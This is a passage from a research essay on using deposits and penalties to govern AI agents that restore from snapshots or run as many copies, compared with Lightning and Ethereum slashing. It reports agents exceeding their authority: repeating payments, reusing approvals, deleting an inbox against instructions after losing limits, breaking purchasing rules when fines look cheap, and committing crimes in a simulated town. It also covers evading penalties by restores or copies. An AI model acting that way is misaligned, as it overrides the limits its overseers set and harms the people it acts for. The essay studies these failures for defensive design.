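| The agent loses its record of something it did | It orders the same goods again | 2.3% |

The figures come from 347 tasks in two public collections of agent tests, TerminalBench and AgentBench. Wu and colleagues ran every task on LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run they restored one randomly chosen snapshot, and a group of analysis agents checked whether any of the five failures followed. The researchers then reviewed the agents' verdicts by hand and found 99.5% of them correct.

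Wu and colleagues counted a state as relevant to security if changing it could alter the outcome of the task. That definition is broad, so these rates don't mean that two thirds of restores lead to a breach of authority. Most of the tasks involved only local files, databases or simulated environments, so few of them had lasting effects on outside services.

The mismatch with the outside world comes closest to superseded authority. It occurred in 28.5% of LangGraph's runs but in none of CrewAI's, whose snapshots were taken before the tasks interacted with anything external. E2B, which saves a whole machine, had no missing or inconsistent internal state, yet 15.9% of its runs had this mismatch.

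### Repeated payments and reused approvals

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested what happens when an agent resumes from a snapshot taken just before an action it can't undo. They used the coding agent Claude Code, running on the language model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank, cloud provider and approval service. The agent carried out the action twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without one.

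The bank guarded against repeated transfers by checking their reference numbers. An ordinary program that retries a payment sends the same number again. The restored agent generated a new one, so the bank treated the second transfer as a separate payment.

Zheng and colleagues also tested single-use approvals. An agent restored to a point just after it received an approval still has the approval but no memory of using it. When the approval service checked only that the approval was genuine, it accepted the used approval in both trials. When it kept a record of used approvals, it refused all of them.

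These samples are small. At the usual 95% confidence level, 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%, and 2 out of 2 with one as low as about 16%. But a service that keeps no record can't tell a used approval from a fresh one, so its acceptance isn't a matter of chance. Two trials can't establish how often an agent would present a used approval. Zheng and colleagues also proposed a recorder, outside the agent, that would compare each new action with those taken before the restore, but they had not built it.

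If a breach is proved from numbered orders and the snapshot includes the order counter, a restored agent may innocently sign a second order 400 that differs from the first, which would look like backdating. The operator could then lose its deposit even though both orders were within the limit, much as a Lightning user can lose a channel balance by restoring an old backup. The counter should therefore be kept where restoring the agent does not reset it.

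An operator can't rely on its software's documentation to know whether finished work will run again. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five agent frameworks and found that no two behaved exactly alike. According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes without repeating completed work, but the tested version repeated completed steps that had outside effects. LangGraph avoided repetition after a planned pause but not after a crash. Two equally careful operators under identical penalty contracts could therefore face different risks if they chose different frameworks.

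### An agent that does not know its authority was cut

No penalty, however large, can deter an agent that has no reason to suspect a breach, just as none can deter a Lightning user whose node publishes an old state by accident. The restored purchasing agent would place the $10,000 order as readily as it did under grant 6.

Experiments on agents that lose track of their limits support this, although they concern lost or faulty memory rather than restores. Long-running agents periodically replace older parts of their conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models legitimate tasks in simulated workplaces that they could finish in a permitted or a forbidden way. In four of these settings, agents took a forbidden action in 87% of runs when their summaries left out the limits, and in none when their summaries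 kept them. In a separate comparison across ten settings, putting the original limits back cut the rate from 62% to zero, even though the forbidden action was still available.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models with rules that included a ban on purchases above $100, much like the purchasing agent's limit. No model broke the ban while it was in view, but after compaction violations rose to 43%. Across five of the models, agents violated a rule in none of the 90 cases where it survived compaction and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Compaction increased violations far more for rules specific to one organisation than for general safety norms, such as not disclosing secrets, which the models often followed without being told. A spending limit is specific to one organisation, and an agent can't infer from general good sense that the company has changed it.

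A restored agent has forgotten its later commitment, and its records still show that it may spend $10,000. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) studied this situation in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, using one model to keep a running record of an organisation's changing permissions and another to act on the record without seeing the original messages. When the record wrongly showed an action as permitted, the acting model took it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the record and repeated the requests, it took the action in 1 of 390 trials. The two models tested in the acting role had both made no mistakes with correct records in a preliminary test, so their errors came from the records they were given.

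An incident from February 2026 had a similar cause. Goldman (2026) reported that an agent run by Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, deleted her inbox even though she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Yue's explanation, quoted by Willison (2026), was that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. A deposit would have compensated her, but it would not have given the agent any more reason to stop, because the agent no longer had the instruction.

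The easiest remedy is to give the agent the current limits. Chen reinserted each rule after every compaction, using about 47 tokens (word fragments), and violations returned to zero. An operator could do the same after each restore, but its software would have to fetch the rule from the company's current records. If it took the rule from the snapshot, the agent would get the outdated $10,000 limit again.

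### An operator who does know

An operator that restores the agent in order to use grant 6 knows what the agent has forgotten, and can choose the snapshot so that it forgets the limit. The agent then breaks the limit in good faith, and a penalty that affected only the agent would leave the operator free to do it again. The penalty therefore has to fall on the operator, as the loss of a deposit from the operator would. The condition derived earlier, D ≥ g/p, then applies to the operator's decision to restore the agent, where g is the operator's gain from the breach and p is the probability that the company catches the breach and collects.

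If the penalty depended on fault, the company would struggle to disprove the operator's claim that the restore was routine, because the operator controls the logs that would show the reason for it. A deposit that the operator forfeits regardless of intent avoids this dispute and also gives honest operators a reason to prevent mistakes.

However, a deposit just large enough to deter deliberate breaches is too small to make the operator guard against accidental ones. In the running example, g is $3,000, p is 0.6 and D is $5,000. An accidental breach also earns the operator $3,000 and costs it an average of 0.6 × $5,000 = $3,000, so the operator has no financial reason to spend anything on avoiding accidents.

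Suppose a precaution costs k per restore, and that without it a restore leads to a breach with probability u. The precaution is worth its cost to the operator if

k ≤ u(pD − g), or equivalently D ≥ (g + k/u)/p.

If refreshing the agent's permissions costs $50 per restore and prevents a breach in one restore out of ten, the deposit has to be at least (3,000 + 500)/0.6, or about $5,830, to make the precaution worthwhile. The rarer the accidents, the larger the deposit has to be. If refreshing prevented a breach in only one restore out of a hundred, the minimum would be about $13,300. The company may prefer to require the precaution in the contract instead, or to make suppliers refuse old grants.

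### A penalty stored inside the snapshot

Restoring an agent to an earlier state would erase some penalties. An operator's software might keep a trust score for the agent, or a budget that shrinks after each violation. If the score or budget is part of the agent's saved memory, restoring an earlier snapshot brings back the old value. The agent also loses whatever it learned from being penalised.

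An operator could exploit this by attempting a breach, restoring the agent if a penalty follows, and trying again. If each attempt escapes detection with probability 0.4, the operator needs 2.5 attempts on average to succeed, and a failed attempt has no consequence except a restore. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem with randomised tests. A release agent that runs a random sample of tests may find a defect, crash before saving the result, and pass the defective software after a restore because the new sample misses the defect.

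Developers can choose what stays outside the snapshot. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores an agent's surroundings and recent history but keeps a separate memory of what went wrong. The system was built to help agents finish long tasks, and it raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods. The separate memory holds facts about past attempts and general knowledge of the environment. It leaves out claims about the agent's current situation because a restore may have made them false.

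The same division would suit a record of penalties. "The operator forfeited $5,000 on 3 June for an order under grant 6" remains true after any restore, but "The deposit is intact" may not, so the agent should check the deposit's current status. Similarly, *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system whose restores preserve the history of approvals and outside effects, while *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) requires a restored version to obtain fresh authority and does not replenish budgets it has already spent.

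Such arrangements are unusual. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a review of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the field. Researchers have focused more on helping agents accumulate and retrieve information than on correcting or withdrawing it.

### When an uncertain agent should check first

A restored agent may know that it could be out of date. For example, it might see from a date that its last saved message is three days old. A penalty can make it worthwhile for this agent to look up the current grant before acting, assuming the agent weighs costs as its operator would. The same reasoning applies to an operator deciding whether its software should make the check automatically.

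Let s be the probability that the agent's authority is out of date, with p and D as before. Acting without checking then costs spD on average, or 4.5 if s is 0.05, p is 0.9 and D is 100. If the agent would gain nothing from an unauthorised act, it should check whenever a check costs less than 4.5.

If it would keep a gain g from the act even without authority, checking is a little less attractive, because a check that reveals the cut also makes the agent give up that gain. For a check that costs c, the condition becomes

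c < s(pD − g).

With a gain of 10, the most the agent should pay for a check falls from 4.5 to 4.

For an agent that can't check, acting is worth g − spD on average, so the agent should refrain once s exceeds g/(pD), about 0.11 in this example. The table shows the agent's average result for an order that earns 10 whether or not it is authorised, when a check costs 3.

| Chance that the authority is out of date | Result if it acts unchecked | Result if it checks first | Best choice if it can check | Best choice if it can't |
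|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 6.9 | Act | Act |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 6.5 | Check | Act |
| 0.20 | −8 | 5 | Check | Refrain |
| 0.50 | −35 | 2 | Check | Refrain |

In the third row, an agent that can't check gives up the order even though it would be permitted four times out of five. A larger deposit makes this worse. If D were 1,000 instead of 100, the agent would refrain whenever the chance of being out of date exceeded about 1%. A company that wants both large deposits and a productive agent therefore has to give the agent an easy, reliable way to look up the current grant.

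The age of the snapshot gives a rough estimate of s. If the company cuts the agent's authority at random times, once every 60 days on average, the chance of at least one cut in t days is 1 − e^(−t/60). That is about 5% for a three-day-old snapshot and 39% for a 30-day-old one. With the figures above, acting from the older snapshot without checking would cost an average of 35 in penalties.

Agents are poor at making this kind of estimate. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on when to look something up again after time had passed, using conversations that covered 76 situations, from share prices to published regulations. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, where guessing would score 50%. Instructions in the prompt helped most models little, but further training showed promise. Newer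 models may do better, but *PACMI* (2026) still describes agents as often failing to notice that a stored memory is no longer valid. It adds that an outdated memory may be highly relevant to the task, so a search by relevance will still retrieve it.

The wording of an agent's notes can also hide their age. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in their runs whose meaning depended on when the agent read them, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". A note that "the current limit is $10,000" will seem up to date whenever the agent resumes. Writing "grant 6, read on 2 June, allows $10,000" instead would at least give the agent a reason to check.

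The agent also has to check its limit after the restore. If it checked just before the snapshot, its saved notes will include a successful check, and it may not check again. Even a genuine check soon becomes less useful if the agent then resumes updating its own notes. Cerruti and colleagues periodically rebuilt the record of permissions from the full history. In one purchasing test, agents took 2.5% of the unauthorised actions requested of them when the rebuild came last, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it.

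General caution works less well than looking up the facts. One of Cerruti and colleagues' safeguards kept a permission only if every source cited for it had the power to grant permissions. This cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but also permitted actions from 93.1% to 53.2%. Periodically rebuilding the record reduced unauthorised actions in all three areas tested, with almost no loss of permitted ones, although the model keeping the record had to read up to three times as much text.

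### When the watcher loses its records

The company, like the agent, can return to an earlier state. Suppose its purchasing system breaks down on Wednesday and its staff restore Monday's backup. The operator acknowledged grant 7 on Tuesday, so the only copy of the acknowledgement may be gone. If so, the company can no longer prove that the operator knew about the cut. Its system may also list grant 6 as current and approve a $10,000 order. A Lightning node restored from an old backup similarly cannot punish the use of states revoked since the backup.

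A supplier, too, might lose its record of the company's notice about grant 7 in a restore and start accepting grant 6 again. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after a restore. The approval service in their experiment refused used approvals because its record was intact. If its operators had restored that record from an earlier copy, the service would have had no basis for refusing them.

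A watcher may also lose track of what it has done about a breach. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between taking the action and saving a record of it. When the agent acted before saving the record, 90 of the 96 workflows went wrong, usually because it repeated the action. When it saved the record first, 93 went wrong because the record showed an action that had never happened.

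A watcher that files claims against a deposit must also choose whether to file each claim before or after saving a record of it. If it files first, a badly timed restore may make it file twice, and it could lose the bond it posted with the second claim. If it saves first, it may end up with a record of a claim it never filed and let the deadline pass. Filing first is safe if each claim has a fixed number and the contract ignores repeats. The number has to come from something that a restore won't change, such as the disputed order's number.

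The deposit must be larger if the company might lose its proof. If it loses the proof one time in ten, p falls from 0.6 to 0.54, and the $3,000 gain requires a deposit of about $5,560 instead of $5,000. The 0.54 figure applies only if the operator can't tell when the proof is missing. An operator that knows about Wednesday's breakdown in advance can wait and use grant 6 then, when the chance of a penalty may be so close to zero that no deposit would deter the order.

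Separate copies of the evidence protect better than a larger deposit. The company could post each acknowledgement to a shared log and send it to a hired watcher. If each copy has an independent one in ten chance of being lost, both will be lost one time in a hundred. Two copies on the same backup system don't give this improvement, because one restore can remove both.

If the company does lose its records, it can't safely ask the operator for the latest acknowledgement, because the operator may prefer to return an older one. The company can instead issue a new grant with a number far above any it could have used, say grant 100 with a limit of $1,000, and get the operator to acknowledge it. The new grant determines what the agent may do from then on, but it can't recover the proof for orders placed between the breakdown and the new grant, so the company should stop accepting new orders until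 the operator has signed.

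## Does a penalty work on an agent that has many copies?

An operator can start several copies of an agent from one snapshot, and a deposit that deters one copy may not deter ten. Lightning doesn't have this problem because copies of a node share one balance and can close the channel only once. Even if Alice installs her node on ten machines, Bob has at most one breach to punish.

An agent's acts seldom exclude one another in this way. Suppose the operator starts ten copies of the purchasing agent from a snapshot taken under grant 6, and ten suppliers still honour the old $10,000 limit. Each copy can place an order that earns the operator $3,000, but the company can take the $5,000 deposit only once.

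### How many copies one deposit can deter

Let B be a deposit that N copies share. All N copies breach at about the same time, and each breach earns the operator a gain G that it keeps whatever happens. The company catches each breach with probability p, independently of the others, and takes the whole deposit if it catches at least one. The chance that it misses all of them is (1 − p)^N, so the operator loses B(1 − (1 − p)^N) on average. The breaches are unprofitable if

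B(1 − (1 − p)^N) ≥ N·G.

The table uses a deposit of 100, a gain of 10 per copy and a detection probability of 0.5.

| Copies | Total gain | Average penalty | Average result for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50.0 | −40.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 87.5 | −57.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 96.9 | −46.9 |
| 9 | 90 | 99.8 | −9.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 99.9 | +0.1 |
| 20 | 200 | 100.0 | +100.0 |

The deposit deters nine copies but not ten. Each additional copy adds 10 to the gain, while the penalty cannot exceed 100. Better detection hardly helps, because eleven copies would still profit even if the company caught every breach.

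An operator that cheats with three copies does worst. A fourth adds 10 to the gain but only 6.25 to the average penalty, so from there on each extra copy improves the operator's result. The company therefore has to check the condition only for the largest number of copies the operator could run, because if cheating with that many isn't profitable, cheating with fewer isn't either.

A deposit just large enough to deter one copy is too small to deter two. In the purchasing example, a $5,000 deposit just deters one copy when p is 0.6. With two copies, the average penalty rises to $4,200, but the gain doubles to $6,000.

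The operator benefits from extra copies only because they act before the company can react. Suppose instead that the copies act one at a time, and that the company catches a breach immediately or never, and stops the remaining copies once it catches one. Each breach then puts the whole deposit at risk, so the deposit only has to meet the single-agent condition B ≥ G/p, which is a minimum of 20 in this example, however many copies there are. A company that can block an operator's orders within minutes may therefore gain more from doing so than from requiring a larger deposit.

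### Separate deposits, caps and single-use resources

The company could require a deposit of G/p for each copy, which works for any number of copies. Ten copies would need deposits of 20 each, or 200 in total. A shared deposit of just over 100 would also deter them, because the operator would lose all of it after one detected breach. But sharing makes accidents more expensive. If each of ten honest copies has a 1% chance of an accidental breach that the company detects, the operator loses an average of 2 with separate deposits and about 9.6 with a shared one.

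Separate deposits also require the company to tell the copies apart. Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for agent "instances", each with its own user, interaction history, tools and memory. But an operator could copy the identifier and its keys along with everything else and run ten copies behind one deposit.

It might also pledge the same money more than once. On EigenLayer, for example, ether (Ethereum's currency) that already backs a person's conduct on Ethereum can also back their promises to other services. Sigma Prime's *Unraveling a Curious Edge Case in EigenLayer's Slashing Accounting* includes an example in which two penalties fall on the same 8 of a user's 32 ether.

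A cap on the total gain of all copies makes it unnecessary to count them. The cap should be no higher than pB, because the operator might let one copy do everything, which could leave the company a single chance to catch it. In the example, that limit is 50, or five acts. The payment service has to keep the running total itself, because if each copy keeps a $1,000 budget in its own memory, ten copies can spend $10,000.

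The closest equivalent to Lightning's funding output is a resource that only one copy can use. The company's payment service could accept each order number once and issue the next number only after checking the previous order. If ten copies each submitted an order numbered 413, the service would reject nine of them. The copies could still breach one after another, but the company could stop accepting orders after the first breach it detects, so a deposit of G/p would be enough. The disadvantage is that the copies couldn't place orders in parallel, and the operator may have wanted ten copies for that purpose.

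Both the cap and the order numbers depend on someone who sees every act. An organisation can arrange this for its own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with "open environments", where agents deal with each other over public infrastructure with no central governing authority. There, suppliers would first have to agree on who keeps the count.

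### Copies that decide alike

The calculation assumed that the company catches or misses each copy independently. But copies from one snapshot may place nearly identical orders, so a check that misses one order may miss them all. In the extreme case, the company catches either every copy or none. The average penalty then stays at 50 however many copies breach, and the deposit fails at six copies instead of ten.

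Whether the penalty works also depends on who decides to breach. Suppose each copy decides for itself and counts the gain from its own breach as its own. If a copy knows that the others run the same model on the same information and will choose as it does, it knows that either all the copies will breach or none will. It should then compare the total gain with the total penalty, as the operator would, and so the penalty deters nine copies.

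The calculation changes for a copy that treats the others' choices as fixed. If N copies share any penalty equally and it expects the others to comply, its own breach costs it 50/N on average. Since it gains 10 from the breach, it loses overall when there are fewer than five copies, breaks even at five, and profits when there are more. If it expects the others to breach, the deposit is probably lost anyway. When three others breach, its own breach adds 6.25 to the average penalty, which is less than the 10 it gains even if it bears the whole increase itself. With four or more copies, expecting the others to breach can therefore be enough to make each copy breach.

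A copy that cares only about its own run may have nothing at stake. The company collects the deposit from the operator, probably after the copy has finished its task and stopped. In that case, the deposit works only if it leads the operator to control its copies better.

### Ethereum's penalty for conflicting signatures

Ethereum already requires deposits from participants that their owners can copy. These participants, called validators, are programs that propose and approve blocks. Each one signs messages with a secret key backed by a deposit, typically 32 ether. An owner can install the key on a second machine, and both machines may then sign. If their messages conflict, the validator loses part of its deposit and is removed from the network, a punishment called slashing.

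Ethereum's documentation, in *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, lists three offences:

- signing two different blocks for the same time slot;
- casting two different votes where the rules allow one;
- casting a vote that "surrounds" another, which in effect changes history.

The two signatures alone prove any of these, because each message specifies its slot or period. The second machine also earns nothing extra, because the network counts each validator's vote once. One deposit per key is therefore enough.

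The penalty comes in stages. A validator with 32 ether immediately loses 0.0078125 ether and then has to leave over 36 days, during which it loses a little more. On day 18 it pays a "correlation penalty", which depends on how much other stake the network has slashed at around the same time. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* gives the formula. If S is the total slashed stake within 18 days either side of the offence and T is all the stake in the network, the validator loses

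32 × min(3S, T)/T

ether. For a lone validator this is close to zero. If 1% of all stake is slashed together, each validator loses about 1 ether, and if a third is, each loses everything.

This is the opposite of the shared deposit, where the penalty per copy shrinks as more copies join in. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* explains that the designers wanted to take the whole balance of every validator in an attack involving at least a third of the stake. A single conflicting vote does little damage, but conflicting votes from a third of the stake could threaten the agreement the blockchain depends on.

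A similar scale might suit agents whose breaches do more harm together. One unauthorised $10,000 order may be a nuisance, but fifty could use up the company's cash. The company could take a small part of a copy's deposit for an isolated breach and the whole deposit from each copy when many breach at once. This would also be lenient towards the occasional accident. But if fifty copies resumed with the same outdated limit, their mistake would look like a coordinated attack and incur the largest penalty. Owners of Ethereum validators can reduce that risk by running different validator programs, which the correlation penalty encourages them to do. An operator who wants identical copies of one agent can't diversify them in this way.

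### Keeping a record of past signatures

Validator software keeps a record of everything the key has signed, to prevent accidental conflicts. *EIP-3076* (Sproul, Saint-Leger and Ryan, 2020) defines a standard format for this record so that owners can move it when they change programs. It gives the example of a program whose clock is a day fast, which causes it to sign votes for periods that have not yet arrived. If the owner then switches to another program without moving the record, the validator risks voting a second time in each of the next 225 periods.

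Under the standard, a program that imports a record must refuse to sign any message that conflicts with the record or dates from before it begins. Some programs keep every past message, while others keep only the latest and refuse to sign for any earlier slot or period. The second method is simpler but also blocks some harmless signatures. A purchasing agent's signing software could use it by storing the highest grant number it has received and refusing to sign under a lower one.

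The record has to be current. Sproul and colleagues warn that exporting an outdated record creates a risk of slashing, so a program should allow an export only after it has stopped signing. Keeping a separate record on each machine also doesn't protect against two machines running at once. Sigma Prime's *Slashing Protection* describes a validator program that locks its database for its exclusive use, but the lock can't stop a second machine that has its own database. A shared record is better. According to Consensys' *Slashing protection*, several instances of Web3Signer, a program that signs on behalf of validators, can connect to the same database, so the record is kept outside all the copies.

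Owners can also make sure that only one copy exists. Lido is a service that pools users' ether and assigns it to validator operators. Its *Slashing prevention* tells owners to delete the keys from the old machine, wait at least an hour, and check that the validator has stopped voting before starting it on the new machine.

### How validators have been caught

The published explanations describe accidents. In February 2021 the network slashed 75 validators run by the company Staked, at a cost of about 18 ether. The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week* reports that Staked had disabled the record of past signatures to try to improve performance.

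Two operators working for Lido made mistakes in 2023 while recovering from failures. Izzy's *Post Mortem* describes how one of them, RockLogic, moved 500 keys to another group of machines after a database fault. RockLogic deleted the keys from the old machines and checked twice that they were gone. The next day, the old machines came back online and didn't vote, which seemed to confirm the deletion. A day later, RockLogic restarted them after an update, and a software bug restored the deleted keys. Both groups voted, and the network slashed 11 validators within about a minute. Lido noticed about eleven minutes later. The projected cost was 13.77 ether.

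In October 2023, Launchnodes lost contact with one data centre and switched to another. It had tried to disable the original machines, but both sets ended up using the same Web3Signer program, which had its record of past signatures turned off. Lido's *Post Mortem* (2023) reports that 20 validators were slashed, at a projected cost of 28.7 ether, including downtime for more than 2,500 others. These accidents happened much faster than anyone could respond, and breaches by agent copies running at the same time might too.

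The largest recent case was on 10 September 2025. According to SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025), the company Ankr accidentally started a second instance of 39 validators with the same keys during maintenance. SSV, which runs each validator through several operators, could not prevent this because the second instance ran outside its system. Another validator on SSV had also signed conflicting votes about an hour and a half earlier, but SSV Labs had not established why.

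In March 2026 the network slashed six validators belonging to a Lido operator. Lido's *Minor CSM Operator Slashing* estimated the immediate penalty at less than 0.047 ether, or about $100, and the final cost at less than 1 ether. The operator's deposit covered it. Lido was still investigating the cause when it announced the slashing. If a penalty exceeds an operator's deposit, Lido takes the whole deposit and doesn't record the rest as a debt, because it doesn't expect anyone to pay it.

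The immediate penalties in 2025 and 2026 were small because an upgrade called Electra had cut them in May 2025, from 1/32 of the validator's balance to 1/4096. The earlier penalty would have cost the six validators about 6 ether. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* had argued that unnecessarily high penalties could discourage owners from making useful changes, such as merging several validators into one.

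Rated's *Slashings* suggests that the cut made little difference to how often validators break the rules. Rated, which tracks validators' performance, had counted 573 slashed keys in 151 events by June 2026. Of these keys, 92 were slashed in the final year, roughly the first year of the lower penalty, and 50 in the year before. Without Ankr's 39 keys, the final year's figure is 53. The numbers are small, but they are what one would expect if most breaches were accidents. They don't measure how many deliberate attacks the threat of larger losses has prevented.

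### Starting again under a new name

Ethereum expels a slashed validator permanently, but its owner can open another with a new key and a new deposit. If an agent's only penalty is a bad reputation, its operator can likewise escape it by retiring the agent and starting an identical copy under a new name.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed this problem for people on the Internet. In the model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free. In each round, some members leave and newcomers replace them.

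If names were permanent, members could cooperate with newcomers and punish anyone who had cheated in the previous round. When anyone can take a new name freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. One response is for everybody to stop cooperating after any offence, which removes the incentive to cheat but lets a single mistake ruin cooperation for everyone. A more robust convention is to make newcomers "pay their dues". They must cooperate with established members even though those members sometimes cheat them, and anyone who changes names has to go through this again.

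Honest newcomers bear part of this loss. If a tenth of the members leave in each round, a member stays for ten rounds on average, and full cooperation would be worth 10 in total. Dues reduce that by about 0.5, or 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable convention does significantly better. The result also favours dues that benefit someone else. A discount from a new purchasing agent passes value to its first customers, whereas restricting the agent to small orders wastes some of the value it could have created.

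Another option is to charge for each name, but the right fee depends on how much money matters to the member. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which it matters 100 times as much to poor members as to rich ones. Cheating once gains a member 1 unit, so the fee must cost a rich member at least 1 unit. The same fee costs a poor member at least 100 units, ten times what an average stay is worth. A fee low enough for poor members to join would let rich ones profit by cheating and returning under a new name.

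A refundable deposit is easier on honest newcomers than a fee. With the earlier figures (G = 10 and p = 0.5), a fee or a deposit of 20 would make cheating and returning under a new name unprofitable. The fee takes 20 from every newcomer, while the deposit costs 1.60 a year if capital costs 8%. An agent that could honestly earn 15 in a year would therefore be worth running with the deposit but not with the fee, provided its operator could raise the 20. The deposit also deters an operator that plans to cheat once and leave, whereas a fee it has already paid does not. But a fee, as Friedman and Resnick note, does not require anyone to judge whether a member has misbehaved.

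They prefer to let people commit to a single name. A trusted intermediary would check each person's identity and certify one pseudonym for them in a given community, using encryption that prevents the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it has certified. Members without a certificate could still take part, but others would distrust them. Honest newcomers could then show that they can't escape their record, without paying dues or revealing who they are.

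For agents, the certificate would have to belong to the operator, since a copy of an agent can use the same key as the original. All copies and replacements would then share one record, and a breach by one would count against all. The intermediary would still have to recognise an operator that applied twice, perhaps through a newly formed company. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to legal identities partly because anonymity lets one person create many fake participants.

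## Do AI agents respond to penalties, and who should bear them?

A penalty can change an AI agent's behavior in three ways. The agent may read about the penalty and take it into account, its developer may train it to avoid whatever led to the penalty, or the operator who lost the money may change the agent or stop using it. In Lightning, the person who decides whether to cheat usually owns the money at stake, so the threat works directly. But an agent's deposit belongs to its operator, and only experiments can show whether the prospect of losing it affects the agent's own choices.

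### Telling an agent about a fine

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve language models, each acting as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company, to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, but a state regulation required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate, and the cheapest of those charged $5,200. Obeying the rule cost the company an extra $2,400. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the fine the company faced, and ran each combination 25 times.

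When the rule was worded as a requirement and no fine was mentioned, ten of the twelve models always obeyed. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still always obeyed, but compliance fell from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B and to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100%.

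A $2,400 fine that is unlikely to be imposed costs less on average than the $2,400 saved by breaking the rule, so a company that cared only about money would break it. Becker's model predicts that choice, but it can't explain why the same AI models followed the rule when nobody had mentioned a fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents apparently treated the fine as the price of being late.

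An operator that tells its agent about a deposit could cause the same problem if the deposit is too small. If the purchasing agent knows only its $1,000 limit, it might comply. If it also knows that a larger order has a 60% chance of costing a $2,000 deposit, it might compare the average loss of $1,200 with the $3,000 commission and place the order.

With a neutrally worded rule and the small fine, news that another company had paid a fine also raised compliance, from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. But ordinary business pressure could outweigh the threat of a fine. Under the same rule and fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time when the employee making the request mentioned an urgent deadline.

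Other experiments give mixed results. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime rates fell as the agents perceived punishment to be more severe. However, the agents were playing citizens of different countries, so the result may partly reflect what the model had learned about people. In the game studied in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players contribute tokens and can pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered those of AI agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents also tended to punish the wrong players.

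*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested contracts with penalties in a simulated market where 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 traded goods for 200 rounds. An agent that signed a contract and broke it had to pay the other party 6 units, twice the value of one traded item. Agents still broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that fell due. Some of these breaches may have come from cheats that the researchers added from round 51, whose programmed behavior no penalty could influence.

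Honest agents earned slightly less with these contracts (1,130 units on average) than with no enforcement (1,209), partly because many agents avoided signing. They earned the least, 685, when agents had to spend their own units to punish each other, and the most, 1,556, when a neutral program could carry out both sides of a trade. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so the small differences mean little.

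### Sanctions in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, observed how agents behaved after being punished. They built a simulated town where ten agents lived for two or three days of game time. They based it on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a population of Grok agents turned violent and died out within four days. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used a newer Grok model for all their agents because they wanted a worst case.

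Each agent took one turn per game hour and had 39 tools for activities such as moving, talking, working and voting. Four of the tools were for committing crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and setting fire to buildings. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and those with more Influence, a kind of status, earned more for their work. From the second study on, each punch or act of intimidation earned the offender 80 Influence.

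The researchers compared several ways of dealing with crime:

- no enforcement;
- a signed record of every action, but no enforcement;
- refusal of every crime before it took effect, or of crimes above a set number;
- sanctions based on witnesses, where a report succeeded at the rate at which police in New South Wales resolve similar crimes (48.6% for intimidation);
- sanctions based on the signed record, where every report of a real crime succeeded.

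Before the main runs of each study, the researchers pre-registered their hypotheses, conditions and run lengths, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. This matters because they had also designed the record-keeping system they were testing. The four studies had 79 main runs in total.

In the first study, signing every action made little difference by itself. Runs averaged 8.7 crimes with a signed record and 12.3 without one. Refusing every crime reduced the number to zero, although agents attempted 87. The second study added sanctions, but agents could report a crime only at the police station, and few went there. The third study let them report from anywhere. The table gives totals for five runs of each condition. Runs lasted three game days in the second study and two in the third. Anchor is one of the ten agents.

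| Study and condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Successful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Second, sanctions based on witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Second, sanctions based on the signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Second, every crime refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third, sanctions based on witnesses | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
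| Third, sanctions based on the signed record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

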